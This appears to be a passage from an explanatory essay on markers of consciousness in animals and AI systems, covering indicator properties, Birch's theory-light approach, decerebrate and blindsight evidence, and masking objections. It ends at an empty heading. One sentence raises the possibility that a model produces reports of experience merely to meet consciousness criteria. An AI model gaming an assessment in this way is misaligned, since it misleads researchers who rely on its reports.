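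These theories can give very different weight to the same finding. Grover and colleagues presented evidence that fruit flies can learn a visual association across a gap of up to 20 seconds, which is a form of trace conditioning. Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, assumes for the sake of argument that a fly needs a global workspace to do this. A workspace theorist would then have strong evidence that the fly consciously perceives the stimulus. A recurrent processing theorist would have almost none, because she thinks access and experience can each occur without the other. She would look instead for signals travelling back through the fly's visual system. Many higher-order theorists would also give the finding little weight, because they require the fly to be aware of its own mental states. In some versions this takes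 a concept of itself, and Gottlieb knows of no evidence that insects have such a concept.

Suppose that the workspace theorist and the recurrent processing theorist each start with a probability of 0.2 that the fly is conscious. If the workspace theorist thinks that a conscious fly is eight times as likely to learn across the gap as a non-conscious one, his probability rises to about 0.67. If the recurrent processing theorist thinks that both are equally likely to learn, her probability stays at 0.2. These figures are invented. Repeating the experiment wouldn't bring the two theorists closer, because they already agree about what the flies can do.

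### Taking markers from several theories

A researcher who can't choose between the theories can take markers from several of them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) does this for AI systems and lists 14 "indicator properties".

| Where the indicators come from | The main idea | What to look for in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing theory | Experience needs feedback within the senses | Feedback loops in the parts that process input; organised, integrated representations of a scene |
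| Global workspace theory | The brain broadcasts conscious contents widely | Specialised modules working in parallel; a limited-capacity workspace with selective attention; broadcast to all the modules; the ability to query modules one after another |
| Higher-order theories | A conscious state is one the subject is aware of being in | Perception that is generative, top-down or noisy; monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise; beliefs and actions that respond to this monitoring; sparse and smooth coding of perceived qualities |
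| Attention schema theory | The brain keeps a simple model of its own attention | A model that predicts and helps to control the system's attention |
| Predictive processing | The brain predicts its input and corrects its errors | Input modules that work by prediction |
| Work on agency and embodiment | Consciousness may need goals and a body | Learning from feedback in pursuit of goals; a model of how the system's outputs affect its inputs |

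Simon and Long (2023), in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*, say that a rigorous assessment is possible partly because leading theories of consciousness have fairly clear indicators that researchers can check for in a system. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) points out that these theories only try to find the neural processes or computations that go with experience. They don't have to explain why any physical process comes with experience.

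Birch co-wrote the 2023 report with 18 others, although he argues against theory-heavy methods for animals. The two positions are compatible, because behaviour is much less informative in AI than in animals. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that a model might even produce reports of experience to meet the criteria for consciousness. That is a reason to examine how the system works rather than how it behaves.

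Butlin and colleagues concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one that satisfied the indicators. A follow-up article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), presents the method as a way to inform people's confidence that an AI system is conscious. It also allows for indicators from theories that nobody has proposed yet.

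A total out of 14 would be hard to interpret, because the theories compete. A system with one indicator from each of the first three rows would score three without meeting all the requirements of any of those theories. A system with all four workspace indicators would score only one point more, but might well be conscious if workspace theory is true. *AI and Consciousness* adds that theories sometimes imply contradictory markers, so a system could be conscious according to one theory and unconscious according to another.

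### If the right computations are not enough

The 2023 report takes as its working hypothesis computational functionalism, which holds that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) points out that this assumption makes AI consciousness possible in principle and makes a system's architecture relevant as evidence.

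Computational functionalism doesn't by itself imply that today's computers could be conscious. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* points out that conventional hardware can't perform some kinds of computation, such as analogue computation. But arguments for computational functionalism often rely on theories about broad functional features of the brain, such as mechanisms that select information for wider distribution, and conventional computers can apparently have these features.

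Biological naturalists believe that consciousness requires a living body. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that real artificial consciousness is unlikely on AI's current path. If he is right, a conventional AI system could have all 14 indicators without being conscious.

For anyone unsure whether computational functionalism (CF) is true, the probability that a system is conscious is:

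P(conscious) = P(CF) × P(conscious | CF) + P(not CF) × P(conscious | not CF)

Suppose a system has most of the indicators, which makes its probability of being conscious 0.5 if computational functionalism is true and 0.01 if it is false. Someone who gives computational functionalism a probability of 0.6 should then give about 0.30 to the system being conscious, while someone who gives computational functionalism 0.1 should give about 0.06. Even if the second person became certain that the system would be conscious on computational functionalism, her probability that it is conscious would rise only to about 0.11. Further work on the indicators can't raise it above that, so she would need an argument for computational functionalism itself to go higher.

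The indicators could still be useful in animals if computational functionalism is false. Suppose that consciousness requires both the right computations and a living body. All animals have living bodies, but only those that perform the right computations could be conscious, so the indicators could still help to distinguish conscious animals from non-conscious ones. They would lose this use if consciousness didn't require those computations at all.

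Researchers can also derive new indicators from other theories. Chandaria and colleagues say the 2025 article argues that the method can go beyond computational functionalism, and they extend it to theories on which consciousness depends on physical causal structure, being an organism or a particular material. Seth thinks conscious AI becomes more plausible as systems become more brain-like or life-like, so on his view likeness to living things would be worth looking for. Adding indicators in this way supports the general method but not the original list, and it makes the choice of theory even more important. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* questions whether we are in a position to judge that any particular AI system is conscious.

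### Birch's facilitation hypothesis

Birch wants a method for detecting consciousness in animals that doesn't require choosing a theory of consciousness. He argues that theory-heavy approaches face what he calls the dilemma of demandingness, which de Weerd explains using workspace theory. The evidence for that theory comes from humans and supports the claim that a full human workspace, including speech, is sufficient for consciousness, but no other animal has one. A bee might have a simpler workspace, but the human evidence doesn't show that a simpler one would be sufficient.

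Theories that set less demanding conditions for consciousness can be hard to confirm. Midbrain theory, for example, holds that consciousness depends on evolutionarily old structures beneath the cortex, so many more animals could qualify as conscious. But confirming it might require evidence from people without a working cortex, and there is very little.

Birch calls the single assumption of his theory-light approach the facilitation hypothesis: conscious perception of a stimulus aids a cluster of cognitive abilities, compared with unconscious perception. He proposes three candidates for the cluster:

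- trace conditioning, or learning across a gap
- rapid reversal learning, or quickly adjusting when the experimenter swaps which of two options brings a reward
- cross-modal learning, or learning to connect stimuli from different senses, such as a sight and a sound

Experiments have yet to settle whether these abilities require consciousness in people. If they do, Birch thinks the case for consciousness in a species grows as researchers find more of the cluster, much as additional symptoms strengthen a diagnosis. The case would be stronger still if masking a stimulus switched the abilities off in the animal as it does in people. Because Birch doesn't claim the cluster is sufficient for consciousness, he doesn't have to decide how much of a human workspace a bee would need to be conscious.

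He also says all currently popular theories are compatible with the facilitation hypothesis. That may be too optimistic, since Gottlieb mentions two views that conflict with it. Some theorists think consciousness is an evolutionary by-product with little or no use, in which case it would be surprising if it helped animals learn.

Others doubt that unconscious perception exists. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual cortex, can respond correctly to things they say they don't see. Many researchers take this as unconscious perception, but the philosopher Ian Phillips argues that these people have degraded conscious vision and are cautious about reporting it. If all perception is conscious, Birch has no unconscious perception to compare with conscious perception.

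The hypothesis also doesn't specify which abilities belong to the cluster. Gottlieb gives the example of a made-up ability called "schlearning". Every theorist might agree that consciousness aids some abilities, even if only one theory allows that it aids schlearning. A researcher who tested animals for schlearning would then be relying on that theory, even if she never mentioned it. So the neutrality of Birch's approach depends on which abilities he chooses.

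### Unlimited associative learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have influentially proposed unlimited associative learning as a marker of consciousness. An animal with this capacity can learn about combinations of features, such as a red and green object that tastes sour, and about new stimuli that trigger no reflex. It can build new associations on those it has already learned, link events separated by a gap in time, and easily revise the value it attaches to a stimulus. Trace conditioning and rapid reversal learning are therefore both forms of unlimited associative learning.

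Ginsburg and Jablonka took the idea of a single marker from research on the origin of life. Tibor Gánti described a model chemical system that met his criteria for being alive, and some versions of it were capable of open-ended evolution. If only a system with all the important features of life can evolve in this way, then open-ended evolution can mark the transition to life even while biologists disagree about which features are essential. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka argued in 2020 that unlimited associative learning marks the transition to consciousness in the same way:

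1. An animal capable of unlimited associative learning must have eight features. These are globally accessible information, feature binding, selective attention, mental representation, integration of information over time, a system of values, agency with a body, and a distinction between itself and other things.
2. There is a consensus that these eight features are jointly sufficient for consciousness, although theorists disagree about which of them are necessary.
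3. So an animal capable of unlimited associative learning is conscious.

This view is bolder than the facilitation hypothesis because it treats the marker as sufficient for consciousness. An animal without the marker might still be conscious if some of the eight features aren't necessary for consciousness.

Irvine doubts that one kind of learning, unlimited associative learning, can stand for all eight hallmarks of consciousness. For several of them, it is partly a new name for ordinary tests. Learning about a combination of features tests for feature binding, trace conditioning tests for integration over time, and reward learning tests for a system of values. Ginsburg and Jablonka had criticised other approaches for merely redescribing their own conditions for consciousness, and Irvine thinks the criticism applies to theirs too.

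The features to do with agency and the body raise a different problem, because tests of learning are a poor way to detect them. According to Irvine, these features amount to an animal's ability to represent its own body in space and to select actions to pursue goals. Other researchers have argued that this ability is sufficient for consciousness on its own, and Irvine would rather test for it directly, for example by studying how animals make decisions.

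She doesn't think any of this is bad for research. Well-established tests of learning exist for a range of animals, and looking for several markers may be useful, since consciousness might have evolved by more than one route. But it does weaken the argument. If an animal can pass the learning tests without having all eight features, passing them doesn't guarantee consciousness, even if the features are sufficient for it. Unlimited associative learning would then be one more marker that raises the probability that an animal is conscious.

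### Evidence on how many theories?

Gottlieb denies that unlimited associative learning is neutral between theories even in this weaker role. He concentrates on trace conditioning, but expects his conclusion to apply to every form of unlimited associative learning, because Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka hold that these forms share underlying mechanisms. He asks what an animal needs to learn across a time gap between two stimuli. He doesn't rely on the human studies of awareness, which he considers unreliable, partly because another experiment found trace conditioning in sleeping people.

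In trace conditioning, the animal has to attend to the stimuli, since distracting people disrupts this learning. It also has to keep the relevant information in working memory, which he equates with keeping it in the global workspace. So for him, trace conditioning is evidence of consciousness only if global access is.

His standard for evidence is stricter than a likelihood ratio above 1. He follows the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who requires that a finding make the hypothesis more probable than not, and that there probably be an explanatory connection between the finding and the hypothesis. In one of Achinstein's examples, a man regularly takes his wife's birth control pills. He almost certainly won't become pregnant, but his taking the pills isn't evidence of that, because the pills don't explain why he won't.

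Gottlieb then asks which theories imply an explanatory connection between global access and consciousness. He counts only theories of how conscious mental states differ from unconscious ones. This leaves out panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic and universal feature of the world, because accepting it wouldn't change how anyone investigates bees.

| Theory | What makes a perception conscious | Is there the right connection with global access? |
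|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | It enters the workspace | Yes |
| Prinz's attention theory | Attention makes it available to working memory | Yes, but Prinz himself classes this as a workspace theory |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback within the senses | No |
| Classical higher-order theories | The subject is aware of being in the state | No |
| Lau's perceptual reality monitoring | A monitoring mechanism tags it, which lets it affect thought | Plausibly |
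| Integrated information | It belongs to a system whose parts form an irreducible whole | Doubtful |
| Attention schema | The theory explains why we claim to be conscious | Doesn't count in its usual form |
| Midbrain | It occurs in the midbrain or an equivalent structure | No |

Trace conditioning is therefore a good marker of consciousness according to workspace theory, a close relative of it, and perhaps Lau's theory. Gottlieb concludes that a theory-light approach built on unlimited associative learning is in fact theory-heavy. The table also undermines the supposed consensus that the eight features are sufficient for consciousness. A classical higher-order theorist could accept that a fruit fly has a global workspace and still deny that it is conscious.

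Much of this depends on requiring an explanatory connection between global access and consciousness. Gottlieb concedes that many theories might be compatible with the weaker claim that access makes consciousness more probable. Recurrent processing theory seems to be one of them. He allows that access without experience might be rare even if that theory is true. If it is rare, perceptions that reach working memory are usually conscious, and access is a useful sign of experience without explaining it.

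He considers a related suggestion, that the brain structures responsible for consciousness might also explain trace conditioning. He replies that consciousness may have different physical bases in different species. This reply is more convincing for flies than for monkeys, whose brains are much more like ours.

A researcher can also treat trace conditioning as evidence without being sure of any theory. In the fruit fly example above, suppose the fly's probability of being conscious is 0.67 if workspace theory is true and 0.2 if some other theory is. If she gives workspace theory a probability of 0.3, and the experiment doesn't change that, her overall probability that the fly is conscious is 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.7 × 0.2, or about 0.34. If she gives workspace theory only 0.1, the result is about 0.25.

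Trace conditioning is still evidence for her in the ordinary Bayesian sense, because both figures are above 0.2. But how much it changes her estimate depends on how much she trusts workspace theory. So Gottlieb may be too strict about what counts as evidence but right that the marker isn't neutral.

### Using theories without settling on one

One response is to accept that markers depend on theories and use them more carefully. De Weerd thinks the dilemma of demandingness arises only if we expect a theory to give a definite answer about each animal. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, a leading workspace theorist, has described consciousness as "just brain-wide information sharing" but also called the capacity to report a key feature of conscious states. The human evidence fits both descriptions, and de Weerd's weighted markers let a researcher use both. An animal that shares information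 across its brain but can't report anything would then have a weak marker of consciousness, and the researcher wouldn't have to decide in advance which description is correct.

The weight given to each marker can change as evidence comes in. If someone with a severe brain injury lacked part of the full human workspace but still described experiences normally, this would suggest that the missing part isn't essential, so a marker that leaves it out should get more weight. But this evidence also comes from a person who can talk, and most of the disputed cases are animals that can't.

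So far, this approach uses one theory that the researcher already accepts. If we shouldn't be confident in any one theory, De Weerd suggests comparing what the leading theories predict about an animal. If the predictions converge, we can become more confident that it is conscious while still doubting each theory. He admits that they may not converge, and that if our understanding is poor enough, it is too early for any theory-heavy approach.

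Agreement between theories is also weaker evidence when the theories are similar. Prinz's theory and workspace theory both connect consciousness with working memory, so their agreement about trace conditioning is unsurprising. Treating them as independent support would exaggerate the evidence, just as counting overlapping criteria separately does.

Ludwig (2025), in *Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness*, argues that we don't need a general theory and can't have one. He thinks different mechanisms produce consciousness in different systems, so no single mechanism will be present in every case. Combining theories wouldn't help, because if some conscious systems have a global workspace and others have higher-order states, then "a workspace or higher-order states" is a list with no obvious place to stop, rather than a unified explanation.

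He proposes that researchers look for features that occur only with consciousness within some limited range of systems. They can find these features by comparing conscious and unconscious performance on the same task. Each theory can then contribute a marker even if it isn't true of all systems. For instance, the brain can integrate information unconsciously, so integration in general is a poor marker, but integrating visual information over more than 100 milliseconds might be a good one in typical human adults.

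The limited range is a problem for the distribution question, because we need some reason to extend a marker from human adults to bees. Ludwig's own view makes such a reason harder to find, because if many different mechanisms can produce consciousness, many may also be able to produce the behaviour.

Even in people, researchers have to decide which performances are conscious. Ludwig cites evidence that people have visual and emotional experiences without focal attention, but a workspace theorist who thinks experience requires attention would reject that interpretation. Similarly, if Phillips is right that blindsight is degraded conscious vision, the tasks people with blindsight can do aren't examples of what is possible without consciousness, and some abilities that researchers had rejected as markers might become candidates again. Researchers can begin this work without a general theory,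 but disputes between theories affect how they interpret the results.

### Whether the method is still theory-light

Birch defined the theory-heavy approach as applying a complete, well-confirmed theory of consciousness. Nobody has such a theory, so the marker method can't become that approach. It could become something closer to what de Weerd recommends, where researchers weight each marker by their confidence in the theory behind it. Gottlieb credits Bayne and colleagues with the point that this would happen if a different theory supported each ability in Birch's cluster.

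Birch's best reply is to rely on experiments rather than on agreement between theories. If people could learn to associate two stimuli separated by a gap in time only when they were aware of the stimuli, every theory would have to accommodate that fact, including recurrent processing theory. Part of the support for using trace conditioning as a marker would then come from the experiments.

This would give a theory-light researcher good evidence about people, and perhaps about animals with similar brains, but weaker evidence about insects. To expect the same connection between learning and consciousness in a fruit fly, we need some idea of why it holds in people, and theories of consciousness disagree about that. So the approach relies more on theory when the animals are less like us, as are the invertebrates Birch designed it for.

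Gottlieb suspects that no ability will turn out to be neutral between theories, and regards this as an indirect argument for the theory-heavy approach. But he accepts that a marker supported by only two theories may justify precautions. A lawmaker deciding whether to protect farmed insects might therefore reasonably act on evidence of trace conditioning, even though it wouldn't settle the scientific question of whether the insects are conscious.

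## Why a marker can be present without consciousness

An insect's ability to learn across a gap in time would be much weaker evidence of consciousness if something with no experiences could learn in the same way. Researchers can test a proposed marker by looking for it in things that are almost certainly not conscious. Mason and Lavery (2022) did this in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* for the behaviour that researchers cite as evidence of pain in fish. They found much of it in rats without a cerebrum, in spinal cords without a brain and even in plants.

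### Mason and Lavery's test

Mason and Lavery call a measure a red herring if it also appears in spinal cords disconnected from the brain, plants and protozoa, humans who are unaware, or decerebrate mammals and birds. They call these "S.P.U.D. subjects", after the initials. A decerebrate rat has lost its cerebral cortex, thalamus, hippocampus and the rest of its forebrain to surgery. The test relies on a separate assumption about each group.

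| Group | Why Mason and Lavery treat its responses as unconscious | Who could object |
|---|---|---|
| Plants and protozoa | Consciousness needs a nervous system | Anyone who attributes experience to single cells or to all matter |
| Disconnected spinal cords | If an animal has a brain, its consciousness depends on the brain | Anyone who thinks a severed cord might have experiences of its own |
| Decerebrate mammals and birds | Mammals and birds need a cerebrum to be conscious | Midbrain theorists |
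| Unaware humans | They report no experience of the stimulus, or are asleep or anaesthetised | Anyone who thinks they had a faint experience, or forgot it |

When harmed, decerebrate rats cry out, turn towards the injury, lick or bite it, and try to escape or attack. Decerebrate chicks make calls that sound contented when they are warm and distressed when they are cold. Morphine weakens tail withdrawal in rats with no forebrain and in rats whose spinal cord no longer connects to the brain. Mimosa leaves close when touched or burned, but they react less to a lit match after being sprayed with the local anaesthetic lidocaine.

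They can also learn. *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, starts to jerk backwards at a vibration that has been paired with electric shocks. Spinal rats learn to hold up a hind leg to avoid a shock to the foot, and after learning this with one leg, they learn it faster with the other. Decerebrate guinea pigs have shown trace conditioning. Decerebrate cats learned which of two tones predicted a shock, and when the experimenters swapped the tones, the cats learned the new pattern.

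This is a problem for several of the eight criteria that Birch and colleagues used for octopuses and crabs. A decerebrate mammal can also tend a wound, respond less after a painkiller and associate a cue with harm. Even a preference for painkillers is doubtful evidence of consciousness if the animal shows it by moving to the place where it previously got the drug, which Mason and Lavery regard as ordinary Pavlovian conditioning. The word "rapid" matters in Birch's proposed marker of rapid reversal learning because the cats learned slowly.

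Mason and Lavery think four kinds of measure are more promising:

- working memory tasks, in which the subject has to use information after a delay
- some kinds of operant learning, in which the subject learns an arbitrary new action, such as pressing a lever, because of its results
- self-report, including ways for an animal to report its own state without words
- higher-order abilities, such as remembering particular past events or recognising oneself in a mirror

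Research on drugs suggests how an animal might report its state. Experimenters can train a rat to press one lever when it has an alcohol hangover and another when it doesn't. Rats trained this way also chose the hangover lever during morphine withdrawal and after an eight-hour shift in their daily schedule, the equivalent of jet lag. Rats trained to press one particular lever after receiving an anxiety-causing drug also pressed it when they met a cat.

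The rats' responses to a signal don't necessarily show how they feel, since a decerebrate pigeon can also use a coloured light to decide whether to peck. Mason and Lavery suggest requiring more than 90 per cent correct responses, since unaware subjects seem to manage 60 or 70 per cent at best. They would also penalise wrong answers and let the animal decline to answer, to find out whether it is confident that it senses anything.

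A marker can survive this test because the subjects didn't show it or because nobody tested them for it. Decerebrate rats couldn't learn to climb onto a platform to escape from water, although rats that had lost only their cortex could. This is some evidence that an arbitrary action needs more than the lower brain. There is no comparable evidence for episodic memory or mirror recognition, and Mason and Lavery say that testing these subjects for them would probably be impossible. Both markers are still candidates partly because some subjects, such as a spinal cord, can't take the tests.

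Calling the responses "red herrings" also overstates how decisive the failures are. Decerebrate animals largely keep their midbrain, so a midbrain theorist could take the rat's cries as a sign of pain. Mason and Lavery accept that their assumption about the cerebrum is disputed and that certainty is impossible for any of the groups. But they point out that some responses, such as simple conditioning, appear in all four groups, so the case against those responses doesn't rest on decerebrate animals alone.

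Mason and Lavery argue that responses equally consistent with awareness and with its absence are little or no evidence of pain, however many an animal shows. But although decerebrate rats lick their wounds, this doesn't show that non-conscious animals do so as often as conscious ones, so wound-licking could still be weak evidence of pain.

The details of the rats' behaviour suggest a better marker, so the test can help researchers improve markers as well as discard them. When the harmful stimulus stops, a decerebrate rat immediately goes back to grooming. It doesn't stay still, keep licking the injury or avoid the experimenter. A researcher who had been recording whether fish attend to a wound could instead record how long they attend to it and what they give up to do so.

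### Blindsight

Of the four groups, only humans can tell us what they experience, which makes blindsight especially important. People with blindsight report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. When asked to guess about what is there, they do better than chance at saying which way something is moving, which of two objects is larger and what emotion a face expresses. They can also avoid obstacles they say they can't see. Other kinds of brain damage have similar effects on touch and smell. Some people with no feeling in part of the body can correctly say where an experimenter touched them.

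If these reports are accurate, discriminating between stimuli isn't sufficient for experiencing them. Some kinds of learning aren't sufficient either. Experimenters damaged the visual cortex of macaques, then showed them a cue in the blind part of the visual field and gave them juice after a delay. The monkeys learned to expect the juice.

When people with blindsight reach for an object, they open the hand by about the right amount for its size, but they can't do this if the experimenter imposes a two-second delay between presenting the object and the reach. The same delay prevents them from reaching around an obstacle. Mason and Lavery take this as a reason to investigate working memory as a marker of consciousness. However, the damaged visual system might produce a weak signal that fades within two seconds, which would explain these failures whether or not memory needs experience. Mason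 and Lavery say that the role of awareness in working memory is still under debate.

The larger dispute is whether people with blindsight see nothing, which Phillips doubts. Their answers can depend on how the experimenter asks the question. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* describes the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which lets people report no experience, a brief glimpse, or one of two levels of clearer experience. Someone who glimpses something without knowing what it is might well say "no" if the only choices are "yes" and "no", and the researcher would then record the glimpse as unconscious perception.

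Researchers can also ask people to bet on their answers. Unaware subjects are often reluctant to bet even when they are answering correctly. That fits the view that they are guessing, but betting measures confidence, and people can also be unsure about something they saw faintly.

### Trace conditioning in aware, unaware and unresponsive people

The dispute about how to measure awareness also affects trace conditioning. In Clark and Squire's experiments, described earlier, people learned that a tone predicted a puff of air after a gap only if they knew the two were connected. Clark and Squire also tested amnesic patients with damage to the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories of facts and events. According to *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation*, the patients learned at a normal rate when the tone and the puff overlapped but failed when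 there was a gap. Clark and Squire proposed that learning across the gap requires conscious knowledge of the relation between the two stimuli, which healthy people have because their memory is intact.

But the amnesic patients were conscious. They could presumably hear the tone and feel the puff, though they lacked lasting knowledge that the puff followed the tone. *In the Blink of an Eye* explains that "awareness" in this debate means knowing whether the puff follows the tone. In other studies, people are unaware of the cue itself, or seem unaware of anything.

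| What the subject is unaware of | How researchers arrange or identify this | Does trace conditioning occur? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the cue predicts the outcome | They question people after training | No, according to Clark and Squire | The questions may miss partial or forgotten knowledge |
| The cue | They mask it, or show it to the blind field of a monkey with brain damage | Yes, in some studies | The subject may have had a faint experience of it |
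| Apparently everything | They test people who are asleep, anaesthetised or unresponsive after brain injury | Yes in some sleepers and patients | Some of these people may be conscious |

A questionnaire given after training can make people look less aware than they are. Suppose it has 20 true-or-false items and the experimenter counts people as aware if they get at least 15 right. Someone who knows eight answers and guesses the other 12 will be classed as unaware about 61 per cent of the time. If that person has also learned to blink at the tone, the experimenter will report learning without awareness. People may also work out the connection during training and forget it before anyone asks. Lovibond and Shanks raised doubts of this kind about the evidence for unaware conditioning in general, including conditioning without a gap.

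In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning*, Mertens and Engelhard (2020) assessed 41 studies in which researchers had tried to hide the connection between a cue and something unpleasant. Studies with better methods were less likely to report that people had learned without awareness. They also found signs that journals had selectively published positive results. They concluded that there was no convincing evidence that people can learn to fear a cue without knowing what it predicts.

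The review's conclusion helps the case for using learning as a marker, because it removes some of the apparent counterexamples. But it isn't evidence that learning requires awareness. The researchers may have failed to keep people unaware, which would leave the question open. The review also doesn't affect the findings about spinal cords and decerebrate animals.

Awareness might also improve people's scores without improving the kind of learning that researchers want to measure. *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* reports that people who understand that a signal predicts a puff of air do better than people who don't, and raises the possibility that the people who understand this are blinking on purpose. If so, conscious knowledge helps people blink at the right moment, but a bee or a rabbit could acquire an automatic response without it.

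There is some direct evidence of trace conditioning with hidden cues. In 2011, Bekinschtein and three colleagues accepted that people could learn across a gap without awareness if the cues were frightening, such as pictures of snakes, but saw no good evidence for it with neutral cues. Discover's *Could a puff of air in the eye offer a way* calls this "a fairly fine distinction". The distinction could be real if evolution gave people a special mechanism for learning about snakes. But then anyone who finds trace conditioning in another species has to ask whether that species evolved to learn about the cue.

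The results from patients are the hardest to interpret. In *Classical conditioning in the vegetative and minimally conscious state* (2009), Bekinschtein, Shalom and colleagues tested people with severe brain injuries using the tone and the puff of air. Patients in a vegetative state have periods of wakefulness but show no outward sign of awareness, while minimally conscious patients show some signs, though not reliably. Some of the patients learned to respond before the puff arrived, but healthy people under the anaesthetic propofol did not.

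Bekinschtein and colleagues considered trace conditioning a plausible test of awareness because earlier work had linked it to explicit knowledge in humans. If that link holds, the patients diagnosed as vegetative who passed the test were aware. But *Fishnition*, a paper on consciousness in fish, cites success in vegetative patients as a reason to doubt that trace conditioning requires consciousness, which makes sense only if those patients were unconscious. Mariano Sigman, one of the researchers who tested the patients, said in Scientific American's *Conditional Consciousness* that either they "have consciousness or maybe the test is wrong".

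How much patients learned predicted how far they would recover over the next year about 86 per cent of the time, according to Scientific American. This makes the test useful to doctors and families, but it doesn't show which of Sigman's possibilities is correct. A patient with more surviving brain tissue would probably be better at learning and more likely to recover, whether or not they were conscious during the test.

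Mason and Lavery conclude that trace conditioning, broadly defined, is a misleading marker of consciousness, although they allow that versions in which the subject learns how long the gap lasts might still require awareness. Their conclusion seems too strong for the human evidence. The studies of awake people are open to the objections about questionnaires and masking, and the patients may have been conscious. Decerebrate guinea pigs provide stronger evidence, as do sleepers if they were having no experiences. Trace conditioning may still be more common in conscious animals than in non-conscious ones, but nobody should treat it as close to sufficient for consciousness.

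### The 2026 objection to masking and rivalry

*The Ethical Impasse of Current Consciousness Science* (Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel, Jun Seo Hwang, Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux, *Neuron*, 2026) traces the problem to the laboratory methods that produce many markers. Its abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Can Neuroscience Measure True AI Consciousness?*, states that most claims about consciousness in animals, fetuses, organoids (small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from cells) and AI rest on markers of a general capacity for processing information.

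The Brighter Side of News' *As AI systems evolve could they really become conscious?* describes the three methods that the paper criticises:

- In masking, as in the tests that Dung recommends, a second image hides the first.
- In binocular rivalry, each eye gets a different image, and people's experience switches back and forth between the two.
- In threshold tasks, a stimulus is so faint that people detect it on some trials and miss it on others.

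Researchers compare trials on which people saw a stimulus with trials on which they didn't, and treat anything that appears only when people saw the stimulus as a candidate marker.

The objection is that the two kinds of trial differ in more than experience. Someone who misses a masked picture of a dog usually also can't say what kind of thing it was or do much with the information, because the mask has weakened the brain's processing of the picture. If a burst of brain activity appears only when people see the dog, it could be a sign of the experience or of the stronger processing that came with it. A crow or a computer might then produce an equivalent signal because it processes the picture well, without experiencing anything.

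Lau and his colleagues would rather study cases in which experience changes while processing stays roughly the same. Blindsight is their best-known example. Another is hemispatial neglect, in which people with brain damage fail to notice things on one side, although information from that side sometimes affects what they do. There may be milder examples in healthy people. Some people report little or no mental imagery yet do well on tasks that seem to require it. In peripheral vision, people may feel that they see more detail than their visual system can process.

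The paper objects to double standards in how researchers judge animals and machines. A simple photodiode, a component that detects light, can register a signal close to its threshold, and engineers can train neural networks to behave flexibly. Someone who accepts such abilities as evidence of consciousness in an animal but not in a machine needs to explain the difference. One explanation could be that animals share an evolutionary history with us, but then that history is part of the evidence, and the researcher should say so. The paper doesn't argue that animals or machines aren't conscious, and according to *Can AI Really Be Conscious?*, AlphaGalileo's press release about it, it doesn't try to settle that question.

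A defender of the method can reply that a marker of processing may still be evidence of consciousness. Suppose that 90 per cent of conscious animals process information in a sophisticated way, compared with half of non-conscious ones. Suppose also that a certain brain signal appears in 80 per cent of sophisticated processors and 10 per cent of the rest, whether or not they are conscious. Then:

P(signal | conscious) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

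P(signal | not conscious) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so finding the signal modestly raises the probability that the animal is conscious. These figures are invented, but they also illustrate a limit of the reply. Once we know that an animal is a sophisticated processor, the signal is 80 per cent likely whether or not the animal is conscious, so the ratio is 1. A researcher who has already watched an octopus solve difficult problems would therefore learn nothing more about its consciousness from finding the signal, or from finding a second and third of the same kind.

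A global workspace theorist has a more ambitious reply. If a mental content becomes conscious by being broadcast throughout the brain, a mask that stops the broadcast removes the experience by removing the processing that constitutes it, so the experiment should find exactly this difference in processing. *Consciousness in the Brain* explains that theories disagree about where sophisticated information processing ends and consciousness begins. Lau and his colleagues can fairly answer that the workspace theorist's reply assumes workspace theory, whereas researchers often present masking experiments as evidence for that theory.

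The Neuron paper's preferred cases are also partly confounded. Its comparison requires perception to remain "relatively intact", in the press release's words, when experience disappears. But people with blindsight can't adjust their grip after a two-second delay, so their visual processing differs from ordinary vision, as does their reported experience. Blindsight does reduce this confound, because people who have it can still discriminate between stimuli, but a marker that is missing in blindsight could be a marker of short-term visual memory. If Phillips is right, people with blindsight may also have more experience than they report.

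### Opposite effects of seen and unseen cues

Another way to answer the objection is to find an effect that processing alone would be unlikely to produce. The experiment by Ben-Haim and colleagues (2021), described earlier, is attractive for this reason. Monkeys and people found a target faster after a long cue on the opposite side of the screen, but slower after a very short one.

The short cue hurt performance, whereas a weaker version of the long cue might be expected to help a little less, or not at all. The natural explanation is that an unseen cue draws attention to its own side, which is the wrong one, while someone who sees the cue can use the rule and look the other way. People reported seeing the long cues but not the short ones, which fits this explanation. A photodiode or a decerebrate animal that merely responded more weakly to shorter signals wouldn't show this reversal.

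The result is better evidence than a simple difference between good and bad performance, but it doesn't completely separate experience from processing. Two unconscious processes could produce a reversal if they needed signals of different strengths. A weak signal might be enough to attract attention, while only a strong one could activate the learned rule. Performance would then reverse as the cue got longer, even in an animal with no experiences. The archer fish also switch from faster to slower responses as the time between cue and target changes, and we don't have to suppose that they see the cue in only one case to explain this.

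Processing alone is a less plausible explanation for monkeys than for fish, because monkeys have brains very like ours and showed the reversal under the same conditions as people who reported a change in experience. To test this explanation further, researchers could use cues of the same strength that people see only on some trials, and check whether the reversal follows their reports. A reversal that depended on the report and not on the strength of the signal would be much harder to explain by processing alone. Researchers would still have to argue from people to monkeys, since monkeys can't confirm what they saw.

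### The gaming problem

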